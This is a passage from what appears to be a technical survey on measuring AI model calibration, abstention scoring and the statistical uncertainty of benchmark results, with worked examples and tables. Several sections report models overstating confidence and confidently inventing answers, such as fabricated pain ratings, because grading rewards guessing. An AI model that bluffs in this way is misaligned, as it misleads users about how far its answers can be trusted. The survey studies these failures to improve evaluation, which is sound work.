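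A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on how its confidence is obtained. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded both stated confidence and token probabilities for the same answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each. Llama-3.2-3B answered about 23% correctly. Its calibration error (explained below; 0 is best) was 0.085 by token probabilities and 0.625 by stated confidence. For all five main models tested, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. On easier benchmarks, the two methods gave more similar results, and neither was consistently better.

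Verbal expressions such as "likely" are less dependable than numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and asked them to choose the best description from a fixed list. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

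Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 means confidence ranks successes above failures no more often than chance.

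The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better.

Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, but state their confidence differently:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
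| 90% on 80 answers (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 100% on the same 80 answers, 80% on the same 20 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 100% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated because it reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.2 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.16. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

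The second model is just as well calibrated, and its confidence scores also help a user find its errors, since 12 of its 20 errors are among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer has higher confidence in 864 of these pairs and the same confidence in 672. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (864 + 336)/1,600 = 0.75.

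The third model ranks its answers in the same order as the second but overstates its confidence. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. Its Brier score is the same as the first model's, although its confidence is more useful. An evaluator who knows the third model's record can read its "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 40%, which makes its confidence match the second model's. This correction, called recalibration, cannot help the first model, because that model gives every answer the same confidence and changing that one number would not separate good answers from bad ones.

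The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating what it really believes. If a model has a chance q of being right and states confidence c, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − c)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)c<sup>2</sup> = q(1 − q) + (c − q)<sup>2</sup>.

Only the last term depends on the model's stated estimate, and it is smallest when c equals q. Calibration error can be 0 even when c differs from q. If the second model replaced all its estimates with 80%, it would discard all its information about individual questions, but its calibration error would still be 0.

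Xia and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that always gave the overall success rate of 50% had a calibration error of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

Ties matter in practice because models tend to output round numbers. The AUROC formula in Rabanser et al. counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. As printed, it would give the first model 0 instead of 0.5, so implementations should add half a point for each tied pair.

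### Separating the Brier score from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. On this scale, a model with 80% accuracy that always states 80% confidence scores 0.84. A model with 95% accuracy that always states 95% scores 0.95, even though neither model's stated confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always states 100% confidence scores exactly its accuracy.

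Above 50% accuracy, the Brier figure rises with accuracy even if confidence never becomes more informative. This also affects the overall reliability score, because the researchers use the Brier figure alone to represent predictability, which makes up a third of that score. They nevertheless describe their metrics as independent of accuracy.

Dividing by a baseline solves most of the problem. A model with accuracy p that always states p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), so an evaluator can report the skill score:

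skill = 1 − Brier/(p(1 − p)).

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always stating the model's average accuracy, and a negative value is worse. The four models in the table have skills of 0, 0.25, 0 and −0.25.

Applied to Princeton's tracker, the formula gives a positive skill for only three of the 15 agents:

| Position on the tracker | Accuracy | 1 − Brier | AUROC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
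| 1 | 74.6% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 71.1% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 62.2% | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.11 |

The agent in third position is the most accurate of the 15 and has one of the highest predictability scores. Yet its calibration error of 0.20, AUROC of 0.54 and Brier score of 0.19 are close to those of the model that always reports complete certainty. These skill scores are approximate because the tracker combines two benchmarks, and a baseline that used the accuracy on each one separately would be slightly harder to beat.

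The skill score becomes unstable when accuracy is close to 0 or 1, because the baseline is then tiny. For an agent that solves 99 tasks out of 100, the score depends largely on the agent's confidence in the one task it failed. Like the Brier score, the skill score also mixes calibration with discrimination. The agent in eighth position has negative skill despite an AUROC of 0.71, so recalibration could make its confidence useful. Evaluators should report AUROC beside the skill score so that readers can recognise such cases.

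### Calibration has improved more than discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues find that recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones, and that Claude models are the best calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, the customer-service test, but has stagnated on GAIA, the web-research test, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors. They suggest that success is easier to predict when an agent has a fixed set of actions than when it searches the open web.

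They credit the better calibration to training that restrains overconfidence, but rising accuracy could explain part of the improvement. An agent that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.45 when it succeeds half the time and 0.15 when it succeeds 80% of the time, even though it has become no better at predicting when it will fail.

The tracker's figures are consistent with this. The last agent has an accuracy of 17% and a calibration error of 0.64. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 81%. The first agent has an accuracy of 75% and a calibration error of 0.07, so its average stated confidence was at most 82%. The two agents may therefore have stated nearly the same average confidence, although the first succeeded more than four times as often. Accuracy cannot explain every case, however, because Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident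 on GAIA.

Discrimination matters most to a buyer who wants to send doubtful cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues tested it by discarding each agent's least confident results and checking whether accuracy rose among the rest. On GAIA, accuracy rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if results were discarded at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even modest discrimination. For most of the models on τ-bench, a customer-service manager who reviewed the least confident fifth of cases would catch about as many failures as one who reviewed a random fifth.

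Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmark. An agent that solves a task and is sure of it will look overconfident if the benchmark's answer is wrong. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved more clearly than any other measure.

### What the evaluator counts

A calibration figure covers only the answers that the evaluator includes. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, asked seven models to rate speakers' pain from transcripts of recordings made while each speaker had one hand in cold or warm water. In some recordings the speakers said their pain rating aloud, but in most they read neutral sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks". The right response to a neutral sentence was to decline to give a rating.

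Calibration error was 0.100 or lower for all seven models, but De and Pavuluri calculated it only on recordings in which the speaker had said the rating and the model just had to copy it. The metric therefore did not measure how the models handled the neutral sentences, which contained no rating. When prompts pressed for a rating on those, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B confidently invented one at rates of 0.53 and 0.76, compared with at most 0.15 for the other five.

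Under prompts that invoked a doctor's authority, the same model also declined anywhere from 18% to 100% of the time depending on the wording, even though the phrasings had the same meaning. One of these prompts ruled out abstaining, so a model that answered was arguably following instructions, but the large difference between equivalent phrasings is harder to defend.

Replies that contain no readable number are another source of error. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked Mistral-7B for its confidence after five versions of each question. After one version, fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five benchmarks contained a number that the software could extract. Averaging over all versions would have hidden this problem, because the share would have been 60% to 70%. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, benchmark and wording from their averages if more than a fifth of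 its replies were unreadable. The Princeton team instead substituted an estimate for each unreadable reply. Either choice alters the reported figure, so a report should state the share of readable replies.

Token probabilities avoid this problem, but the evaluator must decide how to treat tokens that are not answers. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.10 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Its confidence in B is 0.30 if the evaluator uses the raw probability, or 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 if only the valid letters count. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066 for the same model and the same answers.

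Even a good AUROC can mislead, depending on how the confidence estimates are used. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator based only on the difficulty of each question, regardless of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator can identify hard questions to send to a person, but it can't help choose the best of several answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues also tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave stable figures when the prompt changed but hardly distinguished between answers with different meanings.

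### Right, wrong and declined

So far, every model has answered every question. Now suppose Model X answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model Y gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and declines the other 30.

An evaluator can give one point for each right answer, give nothing for declining to answer, and subtract L points for each wrong answer, where L is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Model X, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, scores 60 − 40L. Model Y, with 55 right and 15 wrong, scores 55 − 15L.

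| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 79% |
| Error rate | 40% | 15% |
| Score with L = 0.2 | 52 | 52 |
| Score with L = 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Score with L = 3 | −60 | 10 |
| Score with L = 9 | −300 | −80 |

X has higher accuracy than Y, but Y scores higher once L exceeds 0.2, meaning that five errors do more harm than one right answer does good. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

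Accuracy on attempted questions and error rate can both mislead when reported without other measures. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines 99 has 100% accuracy on attempted questions and an error rate of 0. A penalty score doesn't penalize declining, which is too generous if an employee then has to deal with the question. Reporting the number of right, wrong and declined answers lets readers apply whatever penalty suits their own use.

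### The case against right-or-wrong grading

Right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize wrong answers (L = 0), so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, found this incentive to guess in nearly all the influential benchmarks. The paper argues that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because the main benchmarks would still outweigh them.

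"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

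The rule appears in other forms that look different but rank models identically at any given t. For t = 0.75:

| Form of the rule | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Credit for declining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both scaled | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a 2026 version of the proposal uses the second form. This form can make a poor result look respectable. Model X would score 0.60 per question and Model Y 0.775, while a model that declined every question would score 0.75. A report that uses this form should therefore print the score for always declining beside the results.

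Stating the target is the main difference from older penalty schemes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in each application, which the designers of a general benchmark cannot know. But grading is objective if the instructions state the target, even an arbitrary one, and one model could in principle do best at every target. Without a stated target, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and no imperfect model can be best for every penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want targets added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, because developers already compete on those.

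One objection is that benchmark scores are only one influence on training. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports the reform but notes that developers have already reduced the problem by training models directly for honesty, and considers better benchmarks necessary but not sufficient. Another objection, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, is that the rule rewards caution but does not ensure that a model knows its chance of success. A model with an AUROC of 0.5 can decline more or fewer questions, but it cannot pick out the ones it is likely to get wrong.

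### Who scores this way

Examiners deducted points for wrong answers or gave partial credit for blanks long before AI developers did. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples.

The best-known AI example is the Omniscience index of Artificial Analysis, which tests factual knowledge and deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Ravikumar reports that only three of 36 models scored above zero in the original 2025 study. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 50%, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is a low standard for medical or legal advice. The net score also doesn't show how often a model declines to answer. A model could score 50 out of 100 with 75% right and 25% wrong, or with 60% right, 10% wrong and 30% declined.

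There are few other adopters. Ravikumar mentions a live leaderboard for factual accuracy that shows how often models hedge, and a project that trains models on a three-way reward. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score right, wrong and declined answers separately, and publish the abstention rate and a calibration measure alongside accuracy.

Developers who publish a "hallucination rate" should state the denominator. Model Y's 15 errors are 15% of all questions, 21% of the questions it attempted, and 33% of those it did not answer correctly. For Model X, the rates are 40%, 40% and 100%.

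### Whether models follow a stated target

The proposal works only if models act on the target, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (three to eight billion parameters) on short factual questions. At a target of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

Adding one line to the prompt, telling models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter target made the models abstain slightly less often. One model gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, for example abstaining at one target but answering at a stricter one.

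Poor self-knowledge was only part of the explanation. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability was 80%, a model should have answered at a target of 0.5 and abstained at 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but barely responded to the target when they had to judge their own answers.

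These models are far weaker than the leading ones. Moon reports that in the 2026 version of the proposal, four frontier models did decline more often as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still answered too many questions and scored lower than they would have by always declining.

Studies that stated the penalties in other ways had mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave the penalty for an error in the prompt, and according to Moon's summary, abstention rates barely changed as the penalty varied. *I-CALM* (2026) used a prompt that offered 0.4 points for "I don't know", 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Moon reports that models responded much more to the reward for declining to answer than to the size of the penalty.

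Training has not yet solved the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model on many targets, in which the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the target. Some researchers argue that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every target, contrary to what Kalai and colleagues hope. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model on targets of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Asking the model to keep replies short raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

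Evaluators also have to decide what counts as declining to answer. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, the AI grader classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no explicit statement of abstention in the first sentence. A simpler program that looked only for such a statement in the first sentence found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families.

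An evaluator can instead decide which of a model's answers to keep. Moon made the models answer every question, used P(True) to estimate the chance that each answer was right, and kept only the answers whose estimate was above the target. This kept 46% of answers at a target of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% of questions at every target. Filtering by P(True) scored clearly better at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be certain.

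This method needs questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a realistic probability, and those questions have to resemble the ones the model will be asked. When Moon used one collection of trivia questions for this conversion and tested the models on another, the rule kept 29% of answers at a target of 0.75 and scored below a model that declined every question.

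## Calculating the uncertainty of each figure

How to calculate the uncertainty of a score depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If an agent solves 80% of the 165 GAIA tasks, the evaluator may be describing its performance on those 165 tasks or on web research tasks in general. The broader claim is less certain, because another 165 tasks might have been easier or harder.

### Claims about these items and claims about items like them

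*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on the fixed items of one benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of items that the benchmark is taken to sample. The share of successful runs can be used to estimate both, but the uncertainty differs.

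Evaluators express the uncertainty of a figure as a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated by a sound method would contain the true value.

Benchmark accuracy is the right target when performance on those particular items is what matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. A buyer usually needs generalised accuracy, because customers will send tasks that are not in the benchmark.

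### More items or more runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas that later work on the subject has extended or disputed. Suppose an evaluator runs each of n items K times. If the items are a random sample, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

item variance/n + run variance/(nK).

Item variance is the variance of p, the model's chance of success, across items. Run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. Adding items reduces the contribution of both to the uncertainty, but adding runs of each item reduces only the contribution of run variance. Item variance doesn't contribute to the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed.

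Agents A and B from the opening example are the two extremes. Each has a total variance of 0.16. For Agent A, which always solves the same eight tasks in ten, this is all item variance, so repeated runs add no precision. For Agent B, it is all run variance, so running each item ten times gives the same precision as using ten times as many items.

With K runs per item, where K is at least 2, an evaluator can estimate both run variance and item variance. Run variance is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) over the items, multiplied by K/(K − 1), where p̂ is an item's average score. Item variance is the variance of p̂ across items minus run variance/K. If outcome consistency has already been calculated and corrected for bias, run variance is (1 − outcome consistency)/4.

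The best agents on Princeton's tracker have a bias-free outcome consistency of about 0.80. At 80% accuracy, this means a run variance of 0.05 and an item variance of 0.11. The 95% intervals, in percentage points, are:

| Runs per item | 26 items, generalised | 26 items, benchmark | 165 items, generalised | 165 items, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±15.4 | ±8.6 | ±6.1 | ±3.4 |
| 5 | ±13.3 | ±3.8 | ±5.3 | ±1.5 |
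| 20 | ±12.9 | ±1.9 | ±5.1 | ±0.8 |

Running 165 items five times takes 825 runs and gives ±5.3 for generalised accuracy. Running 330 items once takes 330 runs and gives ±4.3.

Treating all 825 runs as independent is a common mistake. It gives ±2.7, which is about half the correct width for generalised accuracy and nearly twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured errors of the same size when they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. With correct intervals for generalised accuracy, they could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard.

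Zhou and colleagues also calculated that even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On about 80% of the problems, models got the same result in all five runs, so there was little variation to average out. In an illustration by Miller, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the same calculation gives a 42% reduction. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and caution that repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

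The best number of runs per item also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the square root of (run variance/item variance) × (cost of a new item/cost of a run). With their typical variances, five runs per item would be optimal if writing and checking a new item cost as much as 88 runs. They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per item, which is enough to estimate the two variances, and then spending the rest of the budget on new items. An evaluator who wants to report consistency needs repeated runs regardless of this calculation.

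An uncertainty interval based only on variation between runs can be misleading. *Watson & Holmes*, which compares models with human reasoners on 37 questions, placed one model at the 53rd percentile of human performance. The interval was 45 to 61 when it accounted only for differences between runs, but 0 to 91 when it also accounted for the choice of questions and the small human sample.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make runs agree. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. Run variance disappears, but item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, setting the temperature to zero also raises average accuracy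 from 67% to 75%. When a model answers in a single token and its probabilities are available, an evaluator can use the probability of the correct answer as the score, which removes run variance without changing the model's behaviour.

### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues propose a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success are the sum of an AI model's ability and an item's easiness, and the easiness values follow a bell-shaped distribution. Fitting the method to many AI models' results at once lets the evaluator use all of them to estimate how hard each item is.

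The method was tested on simulated data and on 22 leading models across three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but their intervals differed in width. The intervals were widest when calculated from the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, narrower when using several runs per item, and narrower still with the mixed model. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

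The method also separates item variance from run variance. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, models were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more from question to question. Repeating runs would therefore be more useful for the logic questions.

The narrower intervals are trustworthy only if their extra assumptions fit the data. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of these assumptions. For an evaluator with results from many models, the gain in precision is probably worth the work. Someone testing a single agent has less to gain, and readers will find the simple formula easier to verify.

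### Comparing two models

To compare models, an evaluator needs the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 83%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% false-positive rate. If each model answers its own random sample of items once, the number of items per model is

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17)/0.03<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2,600.

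If both models answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item. This removes the variation from items that are easy or hard for both models. With one run each, the variance of the per-item difference is d − 0.03<sup>2</sup>, where d is the share of items on which one model succeeds and the other fails.

| Design | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 2,600 |
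| Same items, models disagree on 16% | 1,390 |
| Same items, models disagree on 6% | 515 |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, so the 16% row is a reasonable first guess. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items, assuming no run variance and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores.

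Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing cancels much of the item variance, so run variance makes up more of the remainder. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test with one run. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with the small gains that Zhou and colleagues report, because those gains concern the interval around one model's score. Wang also found exceptions at low temperatures, where item variance can still dominate.

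For a small paired test with one run per item, an evaluator can use McNemar's exact test. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains, items on which both models succeed or both fail don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any item on which their results differ. The probability that one of the two models wins all six of six such items is 2 × 0.5<sup>6</sup> = 0.03, and the probability that one wins all five of five is 0.06. On the 26 airline tasks, a model therefore has to lead by at least six tasks, or 23 percentage points, to be significantly better at the 5% level.

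*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, gives an approximate rule for planning. With an 80% chance of detection and a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest detectable difference between two models is 3.42 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which they disagree and n is the number of items. With 26 items and 25% disagreement, this is 34 points, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems within a single language. The approximation fails when disagreements are rare. For 26 items and 3% disagreement it gives 11.6 points, but two models that disagree on 3% of items cannot differ by more than 3 points.

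Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference between the models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for repeated runs, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. With 95% intervals and equal standard errors, this rule requires a gap of 3.92 standard errors, while an unpaired test requires 2.77 and a paired test usually requires less. A paired test needs each model's result on every item, so a reader who has only the published averages must use the unpaired test.

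Comparing many models increases the chance of finding false differences. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, and if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average. Evaluators can widen the intervals so that the whole set has 95% coverage. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of how the order of options affects a model's choices, instead used a 1% level and ignored differences below five points, a limit set before the results were calculated.

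### Related items

Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two deviations from the average score. The evaluator then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides by n<sup>2</sup>, where n is the total number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average score.

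The adjustment for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%.

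Repeated runs of one item are also a group, so pooling them as if they were independent is the same mistake as ignoring shared passages. If several items share a passage, the evaluator should average the runs for each item and then cluster by passage.

### Small samples and extreme scores

The ±1.96 rule assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem guarantees this approximately for large samples, the case Miller had in mind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many important benchmarks are too small to rely on the theorem. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with smaller samples. Miller's clustered formula, which is meant for groups of related questions, also failed when there was little data.

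The failure is plainest near 0% or 100%. An agent that solves all 26 tasks has an estimated variance of zero, so the normal formula gives an interval with no width. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the observed score. Its limits, with z = 1.96, are

[p̂ + z<sup>2</sup>/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/(4n<sup>2</sup>))]/(1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n).

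| Tasks solved | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 26 | 66% to 96% | 62% to 91% |
| 25 of 26 | 89% to 104% | 81% to 99% |
| 26 of 26 | 100% to 100% | 87% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes in n items, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 26 successes in 26 items, this gives 87.2% to 99.9%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. All three methods assume independent outcomes, so they suit one run per item.

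Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal-approximation intervals work for benchmarks with thousands of items. They don't name a cutoff, because it depends on the situation, and they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. This argument is convincing for single scores, but for related questions their solution is a Bayesian model of the groups, which takes more care to set up.

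In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested interval methods on simulated and real results with 15 to 100 items. The tests also favoured the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score. For paired comparisons, they favoured the Bonett–Price interval over Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, because Bonett–Price had better coverage in the worst cases and was much faster. It adds 1 to each model's number of wins and 2 to the number of items, then applies the normal formula. For example, if two agents get different results on six of 26 tasks and one agent wins five of those six, the interval for the difference between their scores runs from −5 to +33 points.

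### Intervals for the reliability metrics

Many reliability metrics, including outcome consistency and the Brier score, are averages of item scores. If the benchmark is reasonably large, an evaluator can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these scores by √n, where n is the number of items. Pass<sup>k</sup> with exactly k runs per item and compliance with one run per item are proportions of items, so the evaluator can use the Wilson interval for them. Rabanser and colleagues draw error bars of one standard error, and doubling these gives roughly a 95% interval.

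Robustness ratios and AUROC are not simple averages, so their uncertainty is usually calculated with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws n items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep all runs of an item together, with and without a disturbance, because otherwise the calculation treats related results as independent.

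Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after rewording, so its prompt robustness is 0.90. Suppose also that each task is run once in each condition and the outcomes differ on 12% of tasks. A large-sample approximation then gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.96 for 165 tasks. For 26 tasks, the interval is 0.76 to 1.07, so the evaluator could not tell whether rewording had any effect. Treating the two conditions as unrelated would widen the interval for 165 tasks to between 0.80 and 1.02.

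Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it downward. If rewording has no real effect, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but the cap lowers only the values above 1. With 80% accuracy and the same 12% of changed outcomes, an agent for which rewording has no real effect would average about 0.97 on 26 tasks. Evaluators should calculate the interval from the uncapped ratio.

The number of failures limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. The model in the earlier example gave 90% confidence to 80 answers, 72 of them right, and 40% to the other 20, 8 of them right. Its AUROC of 0.75 is the average of the share of right answers given high confidence (90%) and the share of wrong answers given low confidence (60%). The interval is about 0.64 to 0.86, and over nine tenths of the variance comes from the 20 wrong answers. An agent that fails only two of 165 tasks cannot have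 a meaningful AUROC interval, and about 13% of bootstrap resamples would contain no failures.

The bootstrap is unreliable in small samples. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals for averages were almost always too narrow below 100 items, and advises against them. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with the F1 score, a ratio used to evaluate classifiers. Their Bayesian alternative counts the four possible outcomes, adds 1 to each count, and draws random sets of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters. An evaluator could do the same for a robustness ratio, using success or failure with and without the disturbance as the four outcomes. For 26 tasks, this seems safer than the bootstrap, though nobody appears to have tested it on robustness ratios.

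Chance makes calibration error too high on average. The metric ignores whether each group's confidence is above or below its accuracy, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly over ten groups would have an error of about 0.08 on 165 answers and 0.03 on 1,000. Using fewer groups reduces this bias but can hide real errors, since overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

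*Maya a1* bootstraps calibration error over items with 1,000 draws. This shows how much the figure varies, but it doesn't remove the upward bias caused by chance gaps between stated confidence and accuracy within each group, and resampling adds more of these gaps. A useful check is to generate random outcomes that succeed at exactly the stated rates, as they would for a perfectly calibrated model, and report the resulting calibration error beside the real one. This check is unnecessary for the Brier score, which is calculated without groups.

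### Rare failures

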